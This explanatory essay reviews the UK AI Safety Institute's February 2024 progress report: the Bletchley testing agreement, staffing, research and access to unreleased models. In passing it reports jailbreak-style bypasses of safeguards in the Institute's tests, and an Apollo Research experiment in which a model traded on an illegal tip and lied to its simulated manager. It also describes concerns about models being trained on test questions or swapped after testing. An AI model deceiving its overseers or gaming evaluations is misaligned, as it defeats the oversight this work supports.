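# The UK AI Safety Institute's third progress report (February 2024) and what became of its pledges

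## What was the AI Safety Institute, and what had AI companies agreed to let it test?

Ian Hogarth's *third progress report*, which the government published on 5 February 2024, briefly describes the work of the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. It covers new staff, research partners and plans for the year. Its most important claim is that the Institute had begun to test models from leading AI companies before their release. No law required any company to allow this. The report was therefore one of the few public signs of whether a voluntary arrangement between a government and AI developers was working, though it came from the Institute's own chair.

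### From Taskforce to Institute

The Institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a team that the government set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. On 7 September 2023 ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge "its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI", according to their statement to Parliament. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023) describes "a start-up inside government" whose job was to build a research team that could evaluate such models. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, told MPs that the government had modelled the team on its vaccine taskforce (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

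On 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the Taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed that Hogarth would stay as chair and that the Taskforce's outside advisers would also stay. The Institute did not take over the Taskforce's work on finding ways to use AI in public services, and Labour's Matt Rodda asked Donelan who would now do it.

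A week later, on 8 November 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the Commons committee) questioned Emran Mian, the senior official in charge of digital technology at Donelan's department, DSIT. According to the committee's *Oral evidence*, Mian put the funding at £100 million over that financial year and the next, with a promise to maintain that level until the end of the decade. Asked whether the Institute was fully operational, he conceded there was "definitely more for us to do in the build".

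The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the Institute's remit most fully in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper that Donelan presented to Parliament. The paper lists three functions. The Institute would run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its protections hold. It would also carry out basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public on a voluntary basis.

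The same paper says that the Institute "is not a regulator", that it would not designate any system as "safe", and that it would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The Institute had no legal existence apart from the government, and described itself as part of DSIT (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The most important limit here was its "absence of powers of compulsion", as the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin later put it. The Institute could not make a developer share a model. If it did get a model and found something alarming, it could tell the developer and ministers, but the developer could still release the model.

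### Why test a model before its release?

Pre-deployment testing means that an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. Developers already ran their own tests. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave the Commons committee the example of GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. OpenAI finished it in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, mostly with its own staff and a few contractors. Clifford thought this was responsible but doubted that it would last. OpenAI had no serious competitor in chatbots at that time, but it had several by late 2023, and each month of testing delayed a model's release to customers. He also argued that a private company cannot properly test for the gravest cyber and biological threats, because it doesn't know what they are.

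On the first of these worries, ministers argued that companies should not mark their own homework. The Taskforce's September 2023 report uses the phrase as a reason for having a "neutral third party" develop the tests, and Sunak repeated it at the close of the summit in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. DSIT's paper on the Institute adds that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results.

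The argument that companies shouldn't mark their own homework is a good reason for independent testing, but a private auditor or a university might be able to do that. The case for government testing rests more on secret knowledge. "It's only governments that can test for national security risks," Sunak told reporters, according to Data Center Dynamics. Mian also argued that the science of evaluation was so young that public money would do a lot of good.

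Testing models before release, rather than waiting until anyone could test them, mattered partly because some releases are hard to undo. When a developer publishes a model in full for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, and Clifford told the committee that critics of the practice regard it as "irreversible proliferation". Donelan also expected the next generation of models within about six months and reckoned that a new law would take a year, so a voluntary arrangement was what the government could get in time.

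Clifford also said that testers should get a model in whatever form the public would get it. They would test a chatbot through the chatbot. If customers would be able to train the model further on their own data, testers would need to be able to do so too, and if the developer planned to publish the whole model, testers would need the whole model. The government had not asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because companies were not offering those to the public. It did want what Clifford called "logging-free access", so that the testers' questions would not feed into later versions of the model.

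Three leading developers had told the Taskforce in the summer of 2023 that they would give it access. This required contracts, and officials were still negotiating the terms in November.

### The wording of the Bletchley testing agreement

The understanding that Hogarth relied on in February came out of a closed session that Sunak chaired on the summit's second day. Ten countries and the European Union took part: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended other parts of the summit but not this session. Clifford insisted this had always been the plan, because the session concerned security co-operation among allies.

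The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Officials always spoke of nine developers, although the list has ten names, because Google DeepMind belongs to Google. The Commons committee's report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) says "nine" in the text and lists ten names in the footnote. Clifford counted seven companies that had already made safety pledges to the White House, plus Mistral and a company of Elon Musk's. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, published that week, mistakenly leaves out xAI.

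The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", is the chair's published summary of a meeting, and its wording is noncommittal. The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating to test the next generation of models, "acknowledged" that developers have a responsibility to test for safety, and "expressed the shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice.

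The passage on who does the testing is more specific. Governments recognised a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken for frontier AI models developed within their countries", both before and after deployment. Most of the companies in the room were American. Mistral was French, and Google DeepMind was the only one based in London. Taken literally, then, the sentence leaves most of the work to the United States. A later clause preserves the right of other governments to protect their citizens from models in use on their territory, which leaves the UK free to test but obliges nobody to help. The statement also gives the Institute a "first milestone", which was to have its evaluations process ready for the models due in 2024. That task falls to the British government, and the statement sets no matching task for any company.

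Descriptions of the agreement were firmer than this from the start. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the web page that introduces the statement, uses a stronger verb than the statement does. Sunak went further the same day in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). On 9 November Donelan reported to the Commons in person, while her junior minister Paul Scully (2023) did so in writing. Donelan discussed the agreement again before the Commons committee on 13 December (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

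| Date | Who | What the companies had done |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Nov 2023 | UK government, Chair's statement | "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing |
| 2 Nov 2023 | UK government, web page summary | "agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of" AI models |
| 2 Nov 2023 | Sunak | reached a "landmark agreement" on testing before release, and agreed to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has" |
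| 8 Nov 2023 | Clifford, to the Commons committee | agreed to work with governments "to do pre-deployment testing of those models" |
| 9 Nov 2023 | Donelan, in Hansard | joined "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models" |
| 9 Nov 2023 | Scully | made "commitments" to work with the Institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing" |
| 13 Dec 2023 | Donelan, to the Commons committee | "voluntarily signed up" to allow pre-deployment testing |
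| 5 Feb 2024 | Hogarth | "agreed to work with governments to test their next generation models" |

The accounts use increasingly strong verbs, from recognising to agreeing to committing, and they also differ on who would do the testing. In the Chair's statement, each government ensures that someone carries out external evaluations of models from its own country. Donelan called the testing "Government-led", and Scully said the UK's Institute would do it. But Scully also said, more mildly, that the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, without specifying who would do it.

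Hogarth's version falls somewhere in between. He wrote of "governments" in general, which is faithful to the original. He also wrote that companies "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", which is much weaker than promising to make that happen. But further down, the February report lists "the commitment to pre-deployment testing of AI models" among the summit's achievements, and a reader who had not seen the Chair's statement would naturally conclude that the companies had made a promise.

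### Did the companies promise anything?

A dispute over whether AI developers had broken a promise arose in April 2024, when Politico reported that several of them had not given the Institute access to their unreleased models.

The agreement was not legally binding. On the day, UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the deal was voluntary or binding. Six days later, Clifford told the Commons committee that it was a "non-binding agreement" and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". When Rodda asked in the Commons what would happen if a company stopped co-operating, Donelan replied that the agreement was "monumental" and the start of a process, but did not name any mechanism. Companies can still break a promise that no court would enforce, so the lack of legal force doesn't settle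 what they had agreed to.

There is a fair amount of evidence for the view that the companies made a promise. A prime minister, two DSIT ministers and the summit's chief negotiator all described one, three of them to Parliament within a week of the summit. "All nine of the companies signed up," Clifford told the committee. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, treated the promise as settled. In April 2024 he asked Donelan whether the Institute had had access to new models "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and she answered that its testing was "in line with the agreement we made" (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). There is also hearsay from people who followed the matter and recall policy staff, some of them at the Institute, saying that the companies had made such commitments. Some add that a developer who knew how widely others believed this should have corrected them.

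The sceptics point out that the document contains no undertaking by any named company to submit a model to the UK. In the government's press release on the launch, issued the same day, Amazon said it was "committed to collaborating" with the Institute and Microsoft said it was "committed to supporting" it. Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and OpenAI said they looked forward to working or partnering with it, but none of the six companies offered a model. Ministers had an incentive to present the summit as a success, and a developer still negotiating access terms had little to gain by contradicting the Prime Minister in public.

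The sceptics are right about the text. Clifford told the committee that anyone who read the Chair's day-two statement would see that the companies "agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing", but the word "access" does not appear in it. In its May 2024 report, the Commons committee quoted his words about pre-deployment testing and cited the Chair's statement in a footnote, although the statement does not contain them. Later in the report, the committee referred more cautiously to a "reported agreement". The press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, dropped that caution and quoted Clark as saying that developers had agreed they "would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute". The Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, now has an account on its website that is closer to the original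 statement. *First AI Safety Summit* records only that leaders and companies agreed on "the importance of testing".

The text sets out a shared political position that governments and developers should collaborate on testing, and that testing should happen both before and after release. Refusing all government testing would be hard to reconcile with that position. But a company that worked with the American government and made the British government wait would not clearly breach any commitment, because the text refers to models developed within each country.

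Some companies may have promised more in private. Sunak's remark about "privileged access" must have had some basis, and the three developers already in talks with the Taskforce may well have made commitments that the other six had not. Any such commitments would be in the access contracts, which Clifford described as full of commercial and security secrets, or in what the companies' representatives told Sunak in the closed session. The published statement does not show what either contained.

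## What did the report promise on staff, partners and research, and was it delivered?

Most of the February report covers topics with a better public record than the access contracts, such as staff, partners, research and an international review of the science. Some of the work Hogarth described was already done, some was under way, and a little was only promised. He reported again on 20 May, just before a second summit, held in Seoul, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), here called the May report.

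| Item | State on 5 February 2024 | State on 20 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research directors | Two new hires | Both in post |
| Technical researchers | 23, with an aim of 50 to 60 by the end of the year | Over 30 |
| Partner organisations | Over 20 | No mention |
| Tests in four areas | Under way | Results in three areas |
| Foundational research | News to come "in the coming months" | No mention |
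| International Scientific Report | Principles out, first panel meeting over | Interim version out |

Only the staffing target came with a deadline.

### Research directors

Hogarth began by announcing that Geoffrey Irving would become a research director. Irving had led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind, and his best-known idea is debate, a way to supervise AI systems more capable than people by having them argue against each other before a human judge. When the Taskforce started hiring in July 2023, one potential recruit doubted that it would ever recruit someone like Irving. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, also became a research director, to lead the work on societal impacts. Yarin Gal was already a research director.

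Both hires went ahead. Irving left DeepMind for the Institute in December 2023 but didn't officially start until April 2024, after the February report appeared, as he explains in *Reflections on AISI*. He later became chief scientist and stayed for about two years. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page now lists both him and Gal as "former". Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI in October 2023, became chief technology officer in May 2024 and vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

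The February report also covers two departures, in a paragraph about how the Institute had used the months since the summit to "consolidate and strengthen the team". David Krueger, an assistant professor who had helped to set up the Taskforce, was returning to academia and advocacy after six months. The report is less clear about Rumman Chowdhury, whom the Taskforce had announced as a research director only in October. Hogarth wrote that they would "find other ways of collaborating", "in part so that she can continue to focus on her other projects". He doesn't explicitly say that she was leaving, or give the other reasons that "in part" implies. The trade body techUK (2024) described her as an expert in evaluating social harms from frontier models, so the Institute was losing a senior specialist in societal impacts just as it hired Summerfield to lead that work, though Hogarth does not present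 him as her replacement.

### The target of 50 to 60 researchers

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher. An undated parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament gives 14 researchers at the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name that dates the answer to autumn 2023. By 5 February the Institute had 23, and Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. He called this an aim, but techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* called it a "commitment".

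The Institute grew from 23 researchers to just over 30 by 20 May, adding about two a month. At that pace it would have had about 45 by the end of December. It needed to add nearly three a month from then on to reach 50 by the end of the year, or four a month to reach 60, so the target was within reach, but only if hiring sped up. At the end of May the Commons committee praised the "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to keep empowering the Institute to recruit, according to Research Professional News.

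Whether the Institute had 50 researchers by the end of 2024 remains unconfirmed. Neither *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, November 2024), which reviews the Institute's work, nor TIME's long profile, *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (January 2025), gives a headcount. A minister's answer from February 2024, *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024), gives "roughly 200 officials", but that covers both the Institute and the department's whole AI policy directorate. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed more than 100 technical staff. The Institute therefore passed 60 at some point, unless "technical staff" is a much wider category than "technical researchers", but the page doesn't show when.

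Hogarth's "core KPI", or main performance measure, was the team's total years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from 150 in November to 168 in January. Unlike a headcount, this total can show that a young organisation is hiring people who have worked on advanced AI before. But Hogarth didn't define the experience or say whose years he was counting. The total rises with every hire, and it can rise even when nobody joins, since 23 people who stay for two months gain almost four years between them. If the January figure already included Irving, who had eight years in machine learning, he alone could account for nearly half of the rise. The total also can't show whether the team had enough biologists or security specialists for the tests it was planning. The May report gives no new figure.

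### The partner network

Between its October and February reports, the Institute doubled its network of partners to "over 20 organisations", which were helping to build its tests. The three that Hogarth named were Fuzzy Labs, a British machine-learning engineering company; Pattern Labs, which tests AI systems for security risks; and FutureHouse, an American non-profit that builds AI tools for biology. Their specialities fit the testing plan well, but he didn't explain what each partner was doing or how much the Institute was paying them.

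The May report does not mention the network, and the test results the Institute published with it credit none of the three. The figure of 20 may well be right, but nobody could check it from the two progress reports. A "partner" could also be anything from a major contractor to a university group that had agreed to talk.

### The four testing areas

The February report sets out four areas for testing:

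- Misuse, meaning how far AI makes it easier for people to carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks.
- Societal impacts, meaning the effects of AI on individuals and society, including what people use it for at home and at work.
- Autonomous systems, meaning AI that acts partly on its own, and whether it could copy itself, deceive people or build more powerful AI.
- Safeguards, the protections that developers build into a model to stop harmful use.

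The first results the Institute published came from models already in public use, so they do not confirm Hogarth's claim that it had begun testing unreleased models. The Institute tested five large language models from major developers in April 2024, and it published a selection of the results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It identified the models by colour instead of name.

The chemistry and biology test used more than 600 expert-written questions that the Institute had kept private. People with PhDs or relevant work experience answered questions from the same set, with web search and up to an hour for each. Most of the models did about as well as these experts. But only two experts answered each basic biology question, and only three answered each advanced chemistry question. Another language model marked the answers. It almost never passed an answer that human markers had failed,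 but it often disagreed with them about which answers were partly right. The test also measured knowledge, and someone who can answer questions about laboratory work can't necessarily do it. The Institute planned to address this with randomised trials of how much a model helps people with a task.

To test models' cyber-attack skills, the Institute gave them puzzles that required getting past a security problem to find hidden text. The best models solved more than half of 83 puzzles written for high-school students but made little progress on 12 written for university students. They did about as well on ten new puzzles the Institute had written, so they probably hadn't just memorised published solutions.

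The Institute tested autonomy by giving some of the models software tasks to finish without help. Two models completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour. No model completed any of the longer tasks, which could take an expert four to 20 hours. These results cover only part of the February plan, since the Institute published nothing on whether models could copy themselves or deceive people.

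The results on safeguards were the most worrying. When testers used fairly simple techniques to get round them, all four models in this test complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. One model answered up to 28% of the Institute's private harmful questions even without these techniques.

The Institute published no results on societal impacts, though it acknowledged that studying AI's direct effect on users was important and wrote that it had "research underway". Three days earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had published a criticism of the whole approach, which Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* summarises. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that a model's safety cannot be measured in isolation, and that testers also need to look at how people use the model in particular settings. The work on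 societal impacts was the part of the February plan that came closest to doing this.

Work on societal impacts eventually appeared. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, reports a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, published in *Science*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists "human influence" among the subjects of the Institute's first public overview of its test results, released in December 2025.

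That overview, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also shows how quickly the May 2024 results went out of date. By then models were outperforming PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions and completing more than 40% of hour-long software tasks. They had also started to complete cyber security tasks that usually require ten years of experience. Safeguards had improved, but the Institute could still get round them in every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

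### Foundational research

Hogarth wrote in February that the Institute wanted to "look beyond evaluations" and that readers would hear more "in the coming months" about its foundational research on AI safety. He said the research was meant to develop more tools for measuring AI systems and their risks. That is still close to evaluation, so the promise was narrower than "beyond evaluations" suggests.

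In May he did not return to the subject. Irving's account suggests that the programme barely existed at that point. When he was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on if other people were already covering evaluations. Someone replied, "What do you think?", and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that most of the technical work was still evaluation when he started in April. Soon afterwards, the Institute set up a team on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Irving's work concerned the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The team later split into several, and the Institute now also researches alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended) and control (how to oversee them if they don't).

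The Institute also began to fund outside research. On 22 May 2024 the government published guidance on "systemic AI safety fast grants", according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the Institute's government web page. By November the Institute had invited outside researchers to collaborate on safeguards, safety cases and the science of evaluation, and was offering a bounty for new tests.

The AI Security Institute published its full research agenda on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). This was 15 months after the report, though some of the research had started within months. The institute now reports more than £15 million in grant funding and a budget of £66 million a year, up from about £50 million when it started. It therefore kept Hogarth's promise on a larger scale than he had described.

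### The International Scientific Report

The Bletchley summit had also commissioned an international review of the evidence on AI risk, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. By February the Institute had a set of principles for the review, and the review's advisory panel, with members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, had met for the first time. The February report calls the review "a landmark paper", although the final version did not appear until a year later.

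Bengio's team published an interim version in mid-May 2024. The May report announces it as "the first International Scientific Report" and explains only further down that it was interim and that a final version would be ready before the next summit, in France. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology adopted International Artificial Intelligence safety report* (2025), the final version came out on 29 January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report. This was in time for the Paris summit in February.

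This is the clearest success on the February list, though the Institute deserves only part of the credit. It provided the secretariat, a role DSIT described to the Commons committee as "operational support", while Bengio chaired the drafting team.

### What the May report added

The May report's main announcements included several that Hogarth had not promised in February. The most useful was probably Inspect, the software the Institute had used to run its April tests, which it released in early May for anyone to use and adapt. By November 2024 other governments and some leading AI developers were using it, according to Ilott and Leung, and the Institute was adding dozens of ready-made tests. Inspect fits Hogarth's February description of "further tools for measuring these systems" better than most of the later research does.

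The Institute also gained two foreign partners. A memorandum of understanding with the United States, which the government published on 2 April, committed the two countries' institutes to work together on testing, standards and research. They had run several joint testing exercises by November. The partnership with Canada, which ministers announced on 20 May, was at an earlier stage and covered sharing expertise and exchanging staff.

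The last addition was an office in San Francisco, close to Anthropic and OpenAI, which the Institute planned to open that summer with a research director and a small technical team. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute was offering recruits desks in central London and six other British towns and cities, but none in the United States. This doesn't show whether the San Francisco office ever opened, because it could have opened and since closed.

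## Did the Institute have the access to unreleased models that the report claimed?

The Institute almost certainly tested at least one model before its release in early 2024, probably Google's Gemini Ultra. Hogarth claimed more in the February report, writing of "models from leading AI companies". Apart from hearsay, nothing published by the end of May 2024 shows that a second company had handed over an unreleased model. Officials would not name models or companies, so most of the evidence comes from journalists' accounts and small changes in the government's wording.

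### From "models" to "a frontier model"

Hogarth makes the claim twice in the February report. His opening list of announcements includes having "begun pre-deployment testing for potentially harmful capabilities", and he later adds that the models came from leading companies. He doesn't say how many models there were, how long the testers had each one, or whether they could do more than type questions into it. A team that had received its first login that week could also truthfully say it had "begun" testing.

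Michelle Donelan was no more specific the next day, when she appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Baroness Harding asked what progress the Institute had made on assessing risks. Donelan answered that it was "already testing the models", but that the government was not giving "a running commentary" on which ones, because some of the information was commercially sensitive. Harding said she wasn't sure what this meant for progress and asked again. Donelan then pointed to two documents on AI risk that the government had already published.

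In March, the government again referred to models in the plural. Its press release on the Budget, *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, credits the Institute with the first evaluations by any government of "frontier AI models". In the May report, on the website of what is now the AI Security Institute, Hogarth cited the same Budget announcement for a smaller claim, that "we ran our tests on a frontier model before it was deployed". He added that the Institute had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing and would share more "in due course".

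By 20 May the Institute could point to at least one model that it had tested before release. Hogarth mentioned only one, but he was showing that the April tests of public models were not the Institute's first exercise, and one example was enough for that. Other tests may have been unfinished, or the Institute may have promised to keep them secret. The Budget's plural could also have included models that were already on the market.

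Still, Hogarth had good reason to repeat the February claim in full if he could. By then the press had reported that most of the leading companies were withholding their models, and he could have answered this without naming anyone by writing that several had provided them. He wrote of "engagement" instead, which could mean anything from handing over a model to attending meetings. The change of wording is therefore modest evidence against the idea that several companies had given access by May.

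### How the Institute chose what to test

Donelan had also told the Lords that a document due that Friday would make more information public. This was the AI Safety Institute's paper on its approach to evaluations, published on 9 February. It explains how the Institute chose models but does not name them.

The Institute wrote that it did not have the capacity to evaluate every released model, so it picked those that seemed most likely to have harmful capabilities. Since nobody can measure such capabilities before testing, it relied on rough indicators, such as how much computing power the developer had used in training and how accessible the model was likely to be. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and more potential attackers can use a model that anyone can download. The Institute planned to consider both openly released models and those behind access controls,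 and it hoped to develop better indicators over time.

This approach is harder to apply to unreleased models, because outsiders often don't know how much computing power went into them or how their developers plan to release them. The Institute probably needed companies' help to decide which models to ask for, as well as to get them.

The paper describes four kinds of test:

- Automated sets of questions, which give a broad but shallow picture of what a model can do and show where to look more closely.
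- Red-teaming, in which experts spend time with a model, probing its abilities and trying to break its safeguards.
- Human uplift studies, which compare how much a model helps people with a harmful task with what they could do using existing tools such as web search.
- Tests of AI agents, which are systems that can plan, use tools such as web browsers and act with some independence.

Testing a model with a set of questions requires little more than a way to send it text, but a study with human participants probably requires access for much longer. A company that agreed to "testing" in general could therefore have been agreeing to a brief automated check or to something that might delay a launch.

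The Institute planned to keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the results. It would publish only "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. The lack of published results is therefore only weak evidence that the Institute had little access. But the policy also meant that outsiders could not tell whether the Institute was testing many unreleased models or very few.

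The results in the paper came from work the Institute and its partners had done for the Bletchley summit or earlier. The Institute and Faculty AI, a British company, found that basic prompts could break a language model's safeguards immediately, while more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. The Institute's own researchers tested a series of models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, put a model in charge of a simulated share portfolio and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model bought the shares 70% of the time and frequently lied about the tip to its simulated manager.

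This work shows that the Institute and its partners had some ability to test models, but the Institute didn't describe any of it as a test of an unreleased model. Four days after Hogarth announced that testing was under way, the paper still listed the first milestone from Bletchley, building an evaluations process, as a task to be done. Both can be true, since a team can start testing before its process is complete, but the early tests may have been fairly limited.

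### What the companies wanted to know

Two days before the paper came out, the Financial Times reported that AI companies were pressing the Institute to speed up and explain itself. Unnamed sources said the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the Institute found a fault, according to Gale's summary of the article for China Daily (*AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, 2024).

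The Financial Times also gave the first public indication of which model the Institute had. The newspaper's sources said the Institute had begun testing existing and unreleased models, including Gemini Ultra, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* also mentions Gemini Ultra, and says the Institute had allocated £1 million for capabilities to test jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) and spear-phishing (tricking a chosen person into giving away information). Both retell the same Financial Times article, so they don't confirm each other.

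However, the timing fits Hogarth's claim. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 but did not open it to the public until 8 February, three days after his report. If the sources were right, the Institute was testing an unreleased model from a leading company when he wrote. But it isn't clear how long the Institute had the model, and if it had found a serious problem that week, Google would have had only days to fix it without delaying the launch.

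The companies' questions are harder to interpret. Developers that had already given the Institute access to a model would naturally ask when they would get an answer, but so would developers still deciding whether to take part. The article doesn't make clear which companies were in which position.

Hogarth's reply on LinkedIn answered neither question. It repeated, almost word for word, the February report's sentence about what companies had agreed at Bletchley. According to Gale, a government spokesperson told the Financial Times that testing was "already under way, working closely with developers", and that the Institute would share its findings with them "as appropriate". If it found risks, the government "would expect" developers to take relevant action before launch. This partly answered the companies' second question, but the reported statement gave no consequence for developers that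 failed to act.

### Politico's report and the case against it

On 17 April, the MP Greg Clark asked Donelan about the Institute's access to models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made changes when the Institute requested them. According to Hansard, she told him that the Institute was testing models before and after deployment, but that she could not "get into the specifics of which models" because this was "highly commercially sensitive information". She said the government expected "relevant action" where the Institute found risks, but didn't say whether the Institute had ever asked for a change.

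Later that week Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the Institute access before release. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's summary was that Google DeepMind had allowed tests of its Gemini model, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI "had yet to grant access" to unreleased models. The AI Safety Newsletter, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, puts it more strongly, describing the three companies as having failed to share their models and suggesting that the Bletchley commitments had "fallen through".

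The difference matters because a company that has "yet to grant access" may still be negotiating, or may have had no major model ready to share. The second explanation doesn't fit Anthropic, which released Claude 3 in March 2024. According to the newsletter, Claude 3 was the most powerful language model then available to the public, and Anthropic left the Institute no time to test it before release. Asked for comment, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

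Jack Clark's remark is probably the best evidence that Politico was right about Anthropic. He was speaking under his own name for a company accused of withholding its model, and he would probably have said so if the Institute had tested Claude 3 before release. But he didn't admit that the Institute hadn't tested it, and his remark has no bearing on OpenAI or Meta.

There is little disagreement about Google DeepMind. Politico's account matches what the Financial Times had reported about Gemini Ultra two months earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) later wrote that it had worked with the Institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models", but did not say whether the tests took place before release.

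There are two reasons to doubt that Google DeepMind was the only company. The first is that commercial secrecy could have prevented anyone from correcting Politico. If the Institute confirmed that it was testing a company's next model, competitors would learn that the model existed and might be close to release. A developer that had shared a model in confidence might prefer some bad press to revealing this.

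The other is hearsay. One person who followed the dispute wrote in an online discussion that people at the Institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had said privately that Politico was very wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. This is weak evidence because it is second-hand, its original sources are anonymous, and it identifies neither the model nor which of the two companies was involved. It doesn't justify rejecting Politico's report, but it is a reason not to treat that report as conclusive.

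The need to protect unreleased products also doesn't fully explain why so little was confirmed. Claude 3 was already public when Politico's report appeared, so Anthropic would have given little away by confirming an earlier test. Computer Weekly reported that the Institute also declined to say which companies had made the public models it tested in April. It may have wanted to avoid embarrassing companies whose safeguards had failed, since it relied on their goodwill for access.

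Most likely, therefore, Google DeepMind had given the Institute access by April 2024 and Anthropic had not done so for Claude 3. OpenAI and Meta probably hadn't either, but there is less evidence about them.

### How much could the testers see?

Even if a company gave the Institute a model early, the access might have been too limited for thorough testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published on 17 May, draws on conversations with dozens of people who worked on evaluations in companies, universities and civil society. It reports that access usually meant sending prompts to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. Testers could see the model's responses but not its training data.

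The Ada Lovelace Institute gives two reasons why this matters. Without knowing what is in the training data, testers find it very hard to assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities that nobody has thought to look for. A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on the test questions. The AI Safety Institute partly guarded against this by keeping its methods confidential, since a company can't easily train a model on questions it has never seen.

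Testers may also get access to the wrong version of a model. Small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override safety features, so the results of testing one version may not apply to the next. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the model a company submits for testing differs from the one it builds into its products. Matt Clifford had wanted testers to get models in the form the public would get. That would help only if the developer made no significant changes after the tests, and the February report doesn't mention this condition.

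These criticisms apply to outside testing in general, and the terms on which Google provided Gemini Ultra remain unknown. API access is enough for asking a model hundreds of questions about chemistry, or for checking whether simple tricks get past its safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that it allows "some evaluation" of how a system behaves. But with only API access, testers can't treat a reassuring result as good evidence that a model has no dangerous capabilities. Ministers were presenting the AI Safety Institute's tests as a way to find risks so that developers could fix them, and limited access makes it easier to miss some.

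The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that Parliament should give the Institute legal powers to obtain models, training data and documentation, and to block releases that appear too unsafe. It argued that voluntary agreements were "fraying", because three of the four major developers had not provided the access the Institute requested. It based that claim on "recent reporting", so it isn't independent support for Politico's account. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as the companies that had committed to early access. Meta is not on that list, although Politico reported that it was one of the three companies that had not provided access. If the list is right, Meta may have declined to give access that it had never specifically promised.

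### The Commons committee's demands

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its report on AI governance on 28 May 2024, with a general election approaching, and addressed its recommendations to the next government. The committee's members knew no more about the Institute's access than the public did. Greg Clark had asked the minister about it six weeks earlier and had not received an answer, so the committee relied on Politico's reporting.

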